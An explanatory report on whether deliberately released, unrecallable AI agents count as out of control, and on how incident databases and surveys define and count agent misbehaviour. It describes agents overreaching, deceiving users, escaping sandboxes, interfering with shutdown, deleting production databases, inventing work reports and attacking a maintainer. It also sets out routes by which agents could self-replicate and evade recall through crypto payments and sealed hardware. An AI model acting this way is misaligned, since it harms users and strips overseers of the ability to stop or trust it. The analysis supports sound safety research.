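*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of cryptocurrency and AI, uses the term "Unstoppable Autonomous Agents" for agents that cannot be shut down, whatever their origin or purpose.

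Awkwardly, this answer means that harmless agents count as uncontrolled. An agent that publishes a poem every morning from sealed hardware would count, even though nobody would need to do anything about it. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* makes a related point about computer viruses, which have long spread in large numbers and almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet. Including harmless agents is a problem only for people who want "uncontrolled" to mean "dangerous" as well. The wording "come to operate" could also cause trouble, since an overly literal reader might say that an agent nobody ever controlled did not come to be outside control. That objection doesn't apply to the programmer's agent, because she controlled it until she launched it.

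### No, because someone chose this

On this view, an operator who gives away control has not lost it, just as a woman who gives away her coat has not lost the coat. A bad decision to release an agent should be called misuse if the operator meant to cause harm, or recklessness if she ignored an obvious risk.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) defines a rogue deployment as a set of agents running autonomously "without human knowledge or permission". An agent released on purpose initially runs with both, so it is not a rogue deployment, though it may be a rogue agent under METR's 2024 definition.

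The two terms conflict less than they seem to because they serve different purposes. METR's 2026 report assessed whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could set up operations without the staff's knowledge. It concluded that in February and March the agents plausibly could have started small operations, but could not have made them very hard to shut down. Such an assessment can reasonably leave out anything the staff had approved. METR was not judging cases in which a stranger releases an agent on the open internet.

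The phrase "human knowledge or permission" also doesn't specify whose knowledge or permission counts. An operator may permit a release that the model's developer forbids in its terms of use. If she also permits the agent to copy itself in general, and it spreads to servers she has never heard of, she won't know that those particular copies exist. Someone could reasonably classify the early copies as authorised and later ones as rogue.

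Some of the other definitions also tend to exclude such an agent. The Institute for Security and Technology's definition requires that an AI system breach its authorised constraints, and an agent released without any has none to breach. RAND's definition requires unintended consequences. The European Union's code of practice, as quoted by Barrett and colleagues, lists things that may lead to loss of control, such as misalignment, deception, self-replication and power-seeking, which are all properties or behaviours of the AI. The list does not include an operator's choice to give up control, although it does not claim to be complete.

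Calling a release "loss of control" does not have to make a choice sound like an accident, though supporters of this answer reasonably worry that it will. Krueger thinks prosecutors should be able to charge people who encourage AI systems "to go rogue", so he evidently sees no conflict between calling an AI rogue and blaming a person for it. Qu and colleagues discuss making a self-sovereign agent a legal person that a court could fine or order to stop, but warn that full personhood could shield whoever deployed it. They would let authorities seize the agent's funds but still hold responsible anyone who materially enabled or profited from the deployment.

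For Chin and colleagues, being in control means setting goals, reliably achieving them and being able to change them later. An operator who wants an unstoppable agent and gets one seems to meet the first two conditions, but she has given up the third. If she later regrets the release, she is as unable to stop the agent as someone who never wanted it released.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) counts AI systems actively circumventing or opposing human oversight as active loss of control, whether this results from unintended behaviour or "deliberate design choices". The paper studies only unintentional cases, but its concept of loss of control still includes deliberate ones.

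### It depends on what the agent does next

An agent that its operator released and cannot recall could be considered uncontrolled only once it departs from what the operator wanted. A charitable trust is comparable, since it may carry out a dead founder's wishes for a century. The founder can no longer change the instructions, but nobody thinks the trust is out of control as long as it funds the hospital he named, though they would if it began funding something unrelated.

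There are good reasons to expect some agents to act in ways their operators did not intend. Qu and colleagues point out that an agent trying to earn money may find that spam, phishing or other illicit work pays better than honest work, even if its operator never intended this. Hu and Fangting describe a slower process, in which nobody notices or corrects small changes in the agent's behaviour once the operator is gone. Its memory accumulates, and companies replace its underlying model. The agents that stay in business are those whose behaviour brings in money, whether or not anybody intended that behaviour. Eventually, the original instructions may no longer describe what the agent does.

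This answer usefully distinguishes a machine that is still doing its job from one that is not. But it requires someone to know what the operator wanted, which may differ from what she wrote. Qu and colleagues assume for simplicity that their agents never rewrite their main objective, such as long-term survival or steady revenue. One of these agents could therefore run a phishing scheme without departing from its assigned aim. Bengio gives a more extreme example, in which people ask an AI to fix climate change and it follows the request by designing a virus that kills much of the human population, a result nobody wanted.

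The programmer's wishes can also change. If she decides after a week that she wants her agent to stop, it is now doing something she doesn't want, although its behaviour hasn't changed. A definition could use only her wishes at the time of release, but that would exclude her change of mind, even though that is when she would most want control.

Evidence may also be hard to get. Trusted execution environments are designed to stop outsiders from looking inside, and an anonymous operator may never explain what they intended. Comparing such an agent to a charitable trust may be too reassuring, because a trust has trustees, accounts and a court that can step in, and the agent may have none of these.

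### Six versions of the same release

The three answers are easier to compare on a series of cases that differ in one or two respects. In each case, an operator deliberately starts an agent. In all but the first, nobody else can stop it either.

| What happened | If present control decides | If the origin decides | If departure decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator can stop the agent but does not | Controlled | Controlled; any harm is neglect or misuse | Controlled, though perhaps misaligned |
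| The operator has lost the credentials | Uncontrolled | Uncontrolled, because she lost them by accident | Uncontrolled once it departs from her wishes |
| The operator designed the agent so that nobody can stop it | Uncontrolled | Not a loss of control | Uncontrolled once it departs from her wishes |
| The operator has died | Uncontrolled | Uncontrolled, unless she meant it to outlive her | Uncontrolled once it departs from her last known wishes |
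| The operator told an unstoppable agent to do harm | Uncontrolled | Misuse | Not uncontrolled while it does the harm she wanted |
| The operator told an unstoppable agent to do good | Uncontrolled | Not a loss of control, but possibly reckless | Not uncontrolled while it does the good she meant |

The first case is less clear than it appears in the table. If control includes monitoring, as it does in the glossary of the 2026 Singapore Consensus, an operator who never monitors her agent no longer controls it.

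An agent whose operator lost the credentials is identical to one designed without any. Only the origin answer separates them, and it relies on a fact that may be impossible to check, which is whether the operator gave up control on purpose. An operator who deliberately threw away the credentials can claim she lost them, and she has an obvious motive to do so if the agent does something terrible.

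Hu and Fangting look most closely at what happens when an owner dies. A blockchain cannot distinguish a dead owner from a sleeping one, so the agent keeps running. For Chin and colleagues, death is a complete loss of control for the owner, whatever she intended, because she can no longer set goals. Hu and Fangting's fictional standard requires every agent to have a human owner and a named heir, with a community vote if no heir comes forward. They then try to defeat their own rule. In the last round, an agent buys false identity documents, hires people to pass the biometric checks and names the resulting fictitious human as its heir, so the register shows an owner who does not exist. This is speculation, but it is a useful warning against treating a name on a form as proof of control.

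Whether the agent was ordered to do harm or good makes almost no difference to the verdicts, because none of the three answers depends on how bad the task is. An unstoppable agent that attacks hospitals is plainly worse than one that mends software, but a definition that counts only the first as uncontrolled would need a harm threshold.

The departure answer works worst for the harmful agent. If someone orders an agent to attack hospitals and can no longer call it off, the agent counts as uncontrolled only if it disobeys the order. This can be defended as a claim about misalignment, but people in those hospitals would find it very odd.

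### Released agents so far

In April 2023 an anonymous person set up an agent called ChaosGPT and gave it goals that included destroying humanity and establishing global dominance. It ran on Auto-GPT, an early program that turned a language model into an agent. Bengio soon cited Auto-GPT as a sign that chatbots could become goal-driven systems. ChaosGPT searched for information about powerful weapons, tried to enlist another AI and posted threats on Twitter. It did no known damage, and both its operator and OpenAI, whose models it depended on, could cut it off. It is therefore a case of attempted misuse, even though its posts sounded rogue. Its operator asked for much the same thing as Bengio's genocidal builder, but ChaosGPT was less capable than the machine in Bengio's example.

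An agent known as MJ Rathbun is a better-documented case. In early 2026, after a software engineer rejected code it had submitted to Matplotlib, a popular tool for drawing charts, the agent published a post of about 1,100 words attacking him. Its operator later came forward anonymously, and the engineer's follow-up, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, quotes the operator's statement at length.

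The operator described the project as "a kind of social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on OpenClaw, a free agent program, in an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. The operator gave it very little guidance and, when it reported comments on its work, usually replied "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared. After hearing about the angry reaction, the operator told the agent only to "act more professional", and left it running for six days after the attack.

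The operator could evidently have stopped the agent throughout, since its account went quiet after the engineer asked for a shutdown. The case therefore belongs in the first row of the table, where an operator could have stopped the agent and did not, rather than among releases that cannot be recalled. Krueger nevertheless counts it as rogue AI, and AI Incident Database's *Report 6894* (2026) files it under an incident in which the agent "allegedly" published the post.

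It is harder to say whether the agent departed from its operator's wishes. Its instruction file told it not to "stand down" if it was right, and also not to be "an asshole". The file invited the agent to edit it, and the operator did not know when some of the more combative lines had appeared. The engineer, who was well informed but also the victim, guessed that there was a 75% chance the agent wrote the attack without direction, a 20% chance the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance a human had been posing as an AI. By those guesses, there is a one-in-four chance that a person was responsible for the best-known example of an agent turning on a stranger.

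Spore.fun comes much closer to a deliberate release. It launched in 2024 and runs agents in sealed hardware connected to a blockchain. The agents have their own wallets and social media accounts, raise money by issuing digital tokens, and breed successors. According to *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026), another work of speculative design, such agents already operate "with no human able to reach in and stop them".

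That description is accurate about reaching into the agents but probably exaggerates how hard it is to stop them. Hu and Fangting report that some of the agents died out under market pressure. An agent on this kind of network freezes when it cannot pay for its next transaction, and resumes if anyone sends it money. Qu and colleagues describe today's decentralised agents as limited because most rely on a single source of income, typically joke cryptocurrencies, which a change in a platform's rules could cut off. People can therefore halt a Spore.fun agent by cutting off its funds, even if they cannot command it. Whether it counts as uncontrolled on the present-control answer depends on whether control means being able to stop an agent or to direct it.

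Spore.fun is also a problem for the departure answer. Its agents' descendants began to behave differently from one another, partly through exposure to social media. In most projects that would be a departure, but the makers of Spore.fun set out to let agents evolve. If an operator wants an agent to develop in ways she has not chosen, hardly anything it does can count as departing from her wishes.

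Some agents can spread by copying their instructions without copying the model they run on. An OpenClaw agent's individual character is stored in a few small text files, which it could copy to a rented server in seconds. The much larger model stays on the provider's computers. In the replication that Qu and colleagues describe, the new copy can receive code, keys and memory, then buy access to a model from a service that accepts cryptocurrency.

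The model's provider could still have the power to cut off such an agent after its operator had lost the ability to recall it. But the provider would first have to find it among millions of ordinary customers. MJ Rathbun's operator switched between several companies' models, so no single company saw everything the agent was doing. A provider's control is rather theoretical if it doesn't know which customer to disconnect. For now, agents that nobody can recall are mainly a prediction. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* reports that models have copied themselves on the same machine and can manage many of the steps needed to spread further, but that they cannot complete the whole process unaided and struggle particularly with identity checks.

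### Is publishing a model's weights the same thing?

Some developers publish their models' weights so that anyone can download and run them. Once people have copies, the developer cannot take them back. If a deliberate release means giving up recall on purpose, publishing weights seems to count as one too.

But publishing a model's weights is different from releasing an agent with no operator, because weights do nothing until somebody runs them, and that person can normally stop what she has started. If ten thousand people download a model, each may be an operator in control of her own agents. The developer can no longer withdraw the model, but it never had the power to recall other people's agents.

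The comparison with plans does understate what the developer gives away. A reader of plans still has to build the boat, but a downloaded model works almost immediately. If someone later finds a dangerous flaw in it, the developer can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone use it. Bengio worried in 2023 about a publicly available "recipe" for a rogue AI, because it would take only one genocidal person among the many who could use it. He mentioned open-source models in particular, since people can add their own instructions to them.

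Published weights also make it harder to undo the later release of an agent. If an agent rents access to a commercial model, the company providing the model might disconnect it even after its operator has lost control. An agent that runs its own copy of a model needs only a computer. The developer who published the weights has not released that agent, but has removed one of the few remaining ways to stop it.

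The three answers mostly agree about weights. Nothing is running, so there is nothing to control, and the developer chose to publish them. The departure answer does not apply until someone starts an agent and gives it a task. Stolen weights differ only in that the developer did not agree to release them.

A few cases fall between publishing a model and releasing an agent. For example, a developer might publish a model with a program that starts an agent as soon as someone opens the file, and the agent might then copy itself to other machines. It would be hard to defend calling this merely sharing research, because the developer would have used the people who downloaded the file to release an agent.

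### A worm, some toads and feral cats

The Morris worm is probably the closest precedent in computing. In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself across the early internet. He does not seem to have meant to do damage, but the worm infected computers repeatedly until they became unusable. After Morris realised what was happening, a friend sent out an anonymous message explaining how to stop it, but few people received it in time because the network was clogged. A common estimate is that the worm infected about 6,000 computers.

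Morris released the worm on purpose, could not recall it and had not wanted what it did next, so it counts as uncontrolled on both the present-control answer and the departure answer. It is unclear whether it counts on the origin answer, because he chose to release it but did not choose the scale. The courts did not need to resolve this. A jury convicted him under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and an appeals court held that prosecutors had to prove he intended to gain access without authorisation, but not that he intended the damage. The engineers who cleaned up the machines started work before they knew who had written the worm or why.

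People readily describe Australia's cane toads as out of control, even though they know the toads were released deliberately. Sugar researchers released them in Queensland in 1935 to eat the beetles that were damaging the crop. The toads did little to reduce the beetles and spread across northern Australia, and nobody can undo the release.

European law on genetically modified organisms uses the term "deliberate release" for intentionally introducing an organism into the environment without specific measures to contain it. Such a release requires a risk assessment and official consent beforehand. A separate law governs work with modified microbes in contained facilities, and it uses the word "accident" for a significant unintended release. Because planned releases have their own law, the regulators did not have to decide whether they were a kind of escape.

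Hu and Fangting prefer the comparison with feral animals, meaning domesticated animals that have established themselves beyond human care. Free-ranging cats kill an estimated 1.3 to 4 billion birds a year in the United States. They are behaving normally, using abilities that served people well when the cats lived in barns. An owner is generally responsible for what her animals do, but nobody is responsible for what a feral animal does, so the law discourages abandonment by making it an offence. An animal can therefore be feral while its former owner is guilty of abandoning it.

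A government can trap feral cats and, as a last resort, kill them, but it may have no equivalent remedy for an agent in sealed hardware on a blockchain. Hu and Fangting suggest that control would have to come from the companies an agent deals with, which could refuse it service or freeze any of its money held in currencies they issue. These measures would contain the agent without switching it off. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* notes that some issuers of stablecoins, cryptocurrencies tied to the value of ordinary money, have begun building such controls into their tokens.

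### Responders, courts and researchers need different answers

A responder who has to stop an agent needs to know who can still do so, which could be the operator, a model provider, a server host or someone who can freeze the agent's funds. If nobody can, the agent is uncontrolled and the responder should start working on containment, even if the agent has done nothing wrong so far. The operator's motives matter only if they help predict what the agent will do, so the responder should not wait to find out whether the operator gave up access on purpose or lost it by accident.

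A court or regulator needs to know whether the operator gave up recall on purpose, what she could have foreseen, and whether she could easily have kept a way to intervene. An operator who dies unexpectedly and one who boasts that nobody will ever stop her creation may leave identical agents behind, but only the second has obviously been reckless. To a court or regulator judging the operator's conduct, the agent's present state is mostly evidence of how much harm her decision did.

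Researchers looking for evidence of misalignment need to compare what the agent did with what its operator asked for and meant. An agent that attacks a hospital because someone told it to is evidence of what such agents can do, but little evidence of whether they pursue aims of their own. Counting it as misaligned would make models look more misaligned than they are. MJ Rathbun is more useful to these researchers than ChaosGPT, even though its operator could stop it, because there is a fair chance that nobody asked it to attack anyone.

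A responder, a prosecutor and a researcher could disagree about the same agent without any of them being wrong. Suppose an operator seals an agent in hardware in January and tells it to raise money for flood victims. In June, the agent starts inventing victims because honest appeals bring in too little. A responder should have treated it as uncontrolled since January. A prosecutor would look mainly at what the operator knew and decided before the launch. A researcher would have nothing to record until June, and would then need to find out whether the operator's instructions had mentioned honesty.

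## Which events do incident databases count?

Several organisations keep public lists of AI incidents, and their totals differ widely. As of October 2026, the Vienna Agentic Incidents Database had recorded 30 incidents since 2022 (Mawson, 2026, *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time*). METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad*, a searchable archive of complaints from the internet, has 3,607. All three cover agents that misbehave, but their totals differ mainly because the compilers follow different rules and look in different places. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that, as of July 2025, there was still no consensus on what an AI "incident" is.

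### Harm, near harm and hazards

The AI Incident Database covers every kind of AI, from self-driving cars to deepfakes. It held 1,505 incidents in June 2026, according to *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026). A recent entry on the database's home page concerns a California police officer who used a licence-plate reader system to track a woman he was seeing. The database deliberately includes cases like this, in which the system did what its user wanted. Its founders rejected words such as "accident" and "failure" because they don't cover intended harms, according to *Our First 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (2026), slides for a workshop in May.

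The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. To decide whether the AI was implicated, editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. This test doesn't depend on whether anyone had lost control of the AI or on what the AI was trying to do.

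An event counts as near harm only if something outside the system prevented the harm. A robot that moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power meets this definition, but one that detects the fault and shuts itself down usually doesn't, because a built-in safeguard worked. The British test agent that tried to get malicious code into an open-source project would probably count, since a human maintainer stopped it. An agent that left its sandbox, touched nothing and then stopped probably wouldn't count.

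Editors of the AI Incident Database file a danger that has not yet produced an event as an "issue". McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) introduced this category in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, after a backlog of reports that didn't qualify as incidents. The current guide is the second version, dated 1 October 2026, and editors may depart from its rules when following them strictly would make an entry less accurate. The database's *Defining an “AI Incident”* says the criteria are adaptive because nobody has clearly defined AI itself. Adapting them is reasonable while the technology changes, but it means that entries from 2021 and 2026 did not all have to meet the same criteria.

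The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that separates incidents from hazards. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm.

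A news service collects about 150,000 articles a day and groups those that report the same event. Language models then label each AI-related group as an incident, a hazard or neither. They also label the individual articles, and the event's final label is the most common one among its articles. For example, an event first labeled an incident becomes a hazard if two of its three articles are labeled hazards. A journalist's emphasis can therefore change an event's category, even when the facts are the same.

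The deletion of PocketOS's database was easy to classify. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) cites direct harm to the company and its customers as the reason for its classification. A stranger case is the warning about the dangers of advanced AI that Volker Türk, the United Nations human rights chief, gave in September. The OECD monitor's automated explanation matched the warning to the definition of a hazard, although no AI system had done anything. A count of hazards that includes such warnings will rise when officials issue more of them, even if AI systems behave no differently.

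### Lists of agents that misbehave

METR's catalogue includes only incidents in which an agent took steps that were clearly against its user's intention, but the incidents need not have caused harm. It leaves out tests designed to elicit misbehaviour. METR found 18 of the 44 incidents in its own tests of what models can do and 24 in public documents, and companies supplied the other two anonymously.

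METR scores each incident for overreach and deception. Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope, for example by breaking out of a sandbox or using resources it was not meant to have. Deception is what the agent did to avoid detection or hide its actions. Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. The lowest tier covers agents that stayed within the bounds of the task, and the highest covers agents that resisted an active human investigation or an attempt to shut them down. A language model then ranks the incidents within each tier.

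Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both overreach and deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. But no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught them all.

METR's scoring includes the word "knowingly", so what a model believes can affect its score. One of Anthropic's models published a malicious software package after concluding that it was in a simulation. It would presumably get a lower score for overreach than a model that published the same package knowing the situation was real, even if the package reached the same computers.

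The catalogue is good evidence of how far agents have gone, but METR never meant it to show how often they go that far. METR found more than 100 cheating solutions in its own tests and kept only the most interesting. Of the 24 incidents from public documents, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes alongside new models. Anthropic accounts for nearly half of the catalogue's 44 incidents, perhaps only because it publishes more than other companies. METR also says it can't rule out much worse incidents that companies missed or did not report. The total was still 44 when The Decoder published *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, so the summer's break-ins do not seem to have changed it by then.

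The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, looked instead for AI misbehaviour reported by ordinary users. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) collected about 3.4 million posts from X between October 2025 and March 2026. Each post mentioned AI and included an image or a link to a chatbot conversation. One language model narrowed these to 183,420 possible reports, and another scored each report from 0 to 9. The researchers took the 895 reports that scored at least 5, merged duplicates and removed experiments, which left 698 incidents.

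They define scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, but the 698 incidents belong to a looser category, "scheming-related". An agent that openly disobeys its user can qualify, because disobedience might be a precursor to scheming. A score of 5 means the post shows clear evidence and a mundane explanation is less plausible, but the evidence may be partial or the behaviour minor. About three-quarters of the incidents scored exactly 5. None scored 9, and only MJ Rathbun's attack on the software engineer, which a person may have ordered or written, scored 8.

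Some of the other cases are serious. One coding agent wiped a company's live infrastructure, including two and a half years of students' submitted work. Another misread an instruction to clear a cache and deleted everything on the user's drive. In several cases, a chatbot only lied about its work. Grok, for example, spent months inventing review queues and ticket numbers for a user waiting for edits to be published. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found no catastrophic incidents and report that most of the harm was limited or easy to reverse.

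Mawson's summary of the Vienna database mentions deleted files and databases, cyber intrusions, financial transactions and agents that interfered with shutdown controls. It does not explain how an event qualifies for inclusion. Thirty events in more than four years suggests either a strict standard or a small staff.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) covers almost the same years but is 16 times as large. It catalogues 487 agent-related events that became public between 2022 and early September 2026. Of these, 285 are security flaws that somebody reported responsibly or attacks that researchers demonstrated, and only five of the 285 did any real harm. Across the whole registry, 184 events harmed somebody, and in 81 of those a generative AI system itself took the action. Someone could accurately cite 487, 184 or 81 events from the same data, depending on which ones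 they count.

### Why the totals cannot be compared

| Collection | Does it require harm? | Do tests count? | Main sources | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Harm or near harm | Yes, if they cause harm or near harm | Public reports, largely news | 1,505 by June 2026 |
| OECD monitor | Only for incidents, not hazards | Yes, as part of development | News | Roughly 10 to 30 a day |
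| METR | No | Yes, unless designed to elicit misbehaviour | METR's tests and developers' documents | 44 |
| Shaffer Shane and colleagues | No | No | Posts on X | 698 in five months |
| Kumar and colleagues | No, but they record it | Yes, including demonstrations | Security advisories, research, press, courts and other databases | 487 |

Shaffer Shane and colleagues reasonably excluded experiments because they wanted to know what happens in ordinary use. But the most serious known case of agents acting without permission, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, happened during a test. Applied strictly, their rule would have excluded it even if it had fallen within the study's dates. METR would not have had to exclude it, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking rather than to provoke misbehaviour.

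Each kind of source also misses some events. Shaffer Shane and colleagues point out that newspapers favour novel or emotional stories and stories of serious harm, so databases that rely on news miss many technical failures. They conclude that the AI Incident Database under-represents scheming. That is probably true, but some of the gap comes from the rules for what to include. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to leave out ordinary friction and wrong answers that nobody relied on, so a coding agent that falsely says it has fixed a bug may not qualify. X has the opposite bias, because programmers like to post screenshots of their agents misbehaving, while hospitals presumably don't post their AI failures.

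Sources can also overlap. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* combined the AI Incident Database with another general collection, AIAAIC, which together held 3,754 records. A search for agents returned 979 records, and removing 29 duplicates and 255 that did not fit left 695 incidents. This total is close to the 698 incidents from X only by coincidence, since the 695 come from years of mostly public reports in which an agent failed in its dealings with people, while the 698 come from five months of social media posts.

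Sources also differ in what they count as one incident. Anthropic grouped its break-ins by the company they hit, while the British institute counted individual actions as well as runs. California alleges that OpenAI lost control more than 80 times but doesn't specify the unit. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar problem with a Dutch scandal in which an algorithm helped to wrongly accuse thousands of families of benefit fraud. An editor could record one incident or one for every family.

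Databases count related events differently. Kumar and colleagues give a whole campaign one record, however many victims it has. Atherton and McGregor now let a campaign and its parts appear as separate incidents when both are useful. The OECD's software adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that the software is likely to treat later articles as a separate event. News of the July intrusion came in three bursts over about six weeks, so the software could have recorded it as three events unless it detected the similarity and merged them.

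### How consistently do people apply the labels?

The AI Incident Tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) uses a language model to sort the AI Incident Database's entries by kind of risk, cause and severity. It doesn't look for new incidents. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository, which runs the tracker, somebody caused about half of the incidents intentionally, and only 2% happened before the AI system was deployed. The largest group involves malicious people, mostly committing fraud or running scams.

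A public database includes a laboratory accident only if the laboratory discloses it, so the 2% figure does not show that testing is safe. The break-ins at OpenAI, Anthropic and the British institute all happened during tests, which makes the tracker a poor guide to where agents are most likely to escape.

The labels may also be wrong. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study in which two people with backgrounds in AI research independently classified 10 incidents. They then discussed their disagreements and agreed on answers, which the researchers used to grade eight language models.

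For ratings that run from low to high, the study measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa. A score of 1 means two raters agree perfectly, and 0 means they agree no more than they would by chance. Large disagreements lower the score more than small ones. The two people's agreement on the severity of harm was 0.31, which researchers conventionally call "fair". They agreed more on the level of risk under the EU's AI Act, at 0.56, or "moderate".

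That is poor agreement on something as basic as how bad an incident was. Each person rated 10 kinds of harm for each incident, using the same instructions and reports, so their ratings could differ only because they interpreted that material differently. The MIT researchers attribute the disagreement to incomplete reports, differences in experience and categories that require judgement. A low kappa can also exaggerate disagreement when most ratings are the same, as they might be if most incidents caused few or none of the 10 kinds of harm.

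Without any changes to their instructions, several models matched or beat the human level of agreement on severity and two other sets of categories. Matching the human level means less when that level is only 0.31. On EU risk levels, four of the eight models did worse than chance. After the researchers clarified the instructions, one model, Claude Opus 4.6, matched or beat the human level on all five sets. However, they wrote the clarifications with the same 10 incidents in mind, and they plan to check the result on others. With so few incidents, one changed answer moves some scores by 10 percentage points.

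Shaffer Shane and colleagues got better agreement for their scheming scale. Two experts rated 52 posts with a kappa of 0.70, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.77 against their agreed answers. The researchers chose the posts to include both examples of scheming and cases with no evidence of it, which may have made the task easier. The scores measure how consistently readers interpret a screenshot and can't establish that it is genuine.

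Neither study asked people to decide whether an event was a loss of control. That would probably be harder than rating the severity of harm, because they would need to know who could have stopped the system, and news reports rarely include that information. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) found that existing databases do not systematically record the information needed to identify the causes of incidents.

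### The British firms with "rogue" agents

Surveys can include events that never become public. The News International's *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent went rogue* (2026) reports that 53% of British respondents had seen an AI agent go rogue, compared with 31% across all eight countries surveyed. The Harris Poll surveyed 685 chief information officers for Dataiku, which sells software for building and managing AI.

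Headlines such as *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent has gone rogue* (Cawley, 2026) use the word "rogue". As The News International describes it, the finding concerns agents that broke company policy in ways that affected the business or its customers. A sales agent that gave a customer too large a discount would fit that description, as would the agent that erased PocketOS's database, whether or not anybody could have stopped them.

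The British figure may also come from a small sample. An earlier survey of 600 executives by the same pollster for Dataiku included only 75 from the UK, according to IT Brief New Zealand. If the September sample was about as small, the 53% could easily be wrong by 11 percentage points either way, although the UK would still be above the overall average. Only 49% of the British executives said they could produce an audit trail of an agent's actions, so some of the others may have had breaches without knowing it.

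Other surveys have produced higher figures. Mascellino (2026) reports that 65% of enterprises have seen AI agents act beyond their intended scope, and Kelly (2026) reports that 88% of UK firms had an "agentic security incident" in the past year. The 53% and the 88% both describe British firms in the autumn of 2026, and the wording surely accounts for some of the difference. All three figures are percentages of companies, so a company with one incident counts as much as a company with a thousand, and nobody can convert the percentages into a number of incidents.

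### Where would a deliberately released agent go?

The databases would contain very little about the flood-appeal agent in January, when its operator seals it in hardware. Most would include it in June, when it starts inventing victims, but their entries would leave out the fact that nobody could switch it off.

In the AI Incident Database, the release would be an issue at most, because no harm or near harm had occurred yet. The case would become an incident once donors lost money in June. Editors would name the operator as the deployer, a role that covers anyone who authorised or intentionally used the system. They would not need to decide whether the fraud was her idea, because the database includes deliberate harm as well as accidents.

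The optional field for responsible parties is hard to fill in, however. The AI Incident Database defines these parties as those with operational control over the system or over those who had such control. From January, nobody has operational control of this agent, so an editor would have to leave the field blank or name an operator who can no longer control it. Other optional fields record whether the event was a near miss and how deliberate it probably was, but a single answer about intent can't show both that she released the agent on purpose and that she didn't intend the fraud.

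The OECD's monitor could include the January release as a hazard if newspapers covered it and the software classified it as something that could plausibly lead to harm. If an official's warning can meet the definition of a hazard, an agent that has a bank account and can't be stopped should too. The release would become an incident in June. The words "development, use or malfunction" cover fraud whether or not the operator planned it.

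The MIT tracker would label the agent's case only after the AI Incident Database had accepted it as an incident. It would label the timing as after deployment and the actor, presumably, as the AI. Intent would be hard to label, as with the July break-in, because the agent meant to deceive the donors but the operator may not have.

METR's catalogue would exclude the agent in January, because it was doing what its user wanted. It could qualify in June if the fraud was clearly against the operator's intention. If she had ordered the fraud, it would never qualify, however much money the agent stole. ChaosGPT doesn't qualify either, because it was instructed to destroy humanity. This rule suits a list of misaligned agents, but it makes the list a poor guide to how many agents are running beyond anyone's control. The method used by Shaffer Shane and colleagues would find the agent only if a donor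 posted a revealing conversation, because nobody could look inside the sealed hardware.

Kumar and colleagues come closest to recording the relevant facts. They note how autonomous each system was, who acted, whether harm resulted and whether the agent got past any safeguards. But they left the safeguard data out of their statistics because too few of the original reports included it. A field for recall would have the same problem, at least until journalists and companies routinely reported who could stop an agent.

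### What a rising count means

The AI Incident Database has roughly doubled in two years, from the 750 or so incidents that Paeth and colleagues reviewed in 2024. Much of the growth seems to come from criminals using better tools, not from rogue agents. Systems that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of the reported incidents, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository, and fraud and manipulation made up a growing share between 2021 and 2025. The repository's *AI Incident Tracker* also shows that the proportion of incidents caused by people rather than by AI has risen every year since 2021.

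Changes in method can also change incident totals. The OECD replaced its older classification software in November 2024 and has been relabelling earlier events to match. Until it finishes, a jump in the count around that date could come from the software. The AI Incident Database's new rule on campaigns could add entries even if the number of events hasn't risen.

The best evidence that misbehaviour by agents really is increasing comes from Shaffer Shane and colleagues, who found 65 incidents in the first month of their study and 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase. They applied the same scoring rules throughout, so a wider definition can't explain the increase. A general rise in complaints doesn't explain all of it either, because the number of possible reports grew only 1.7-fold, and posts that mentioned AI along with any negative reaction grew 1.3-fold.

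More reporting could still explain some of the increase. People may have learned to post clearer screenshots, which would lift more reports over the threshold even if agents behaved no worse. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. Their statistical tests make it very unlikely that the rise was random day-to-day variation, but they can't distinguish a change in agents' behavior from a change in what users post.

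Even a real increase in incidents would not prove that agents had become less obedient. If people ran five times as many agents in March as in October, and each was just as likely to misbehave, the count would rise about fivefold. Shaffer Shane and colleagues mention wider use as one possible cause, but nobody outside the AI companies knows how many agents were running. Kumar and colleagues decline to estimate failure rates from their registry for the same reason. They cite NASA's warning that reports to its confidential system for pilots do not measure how often something happens.

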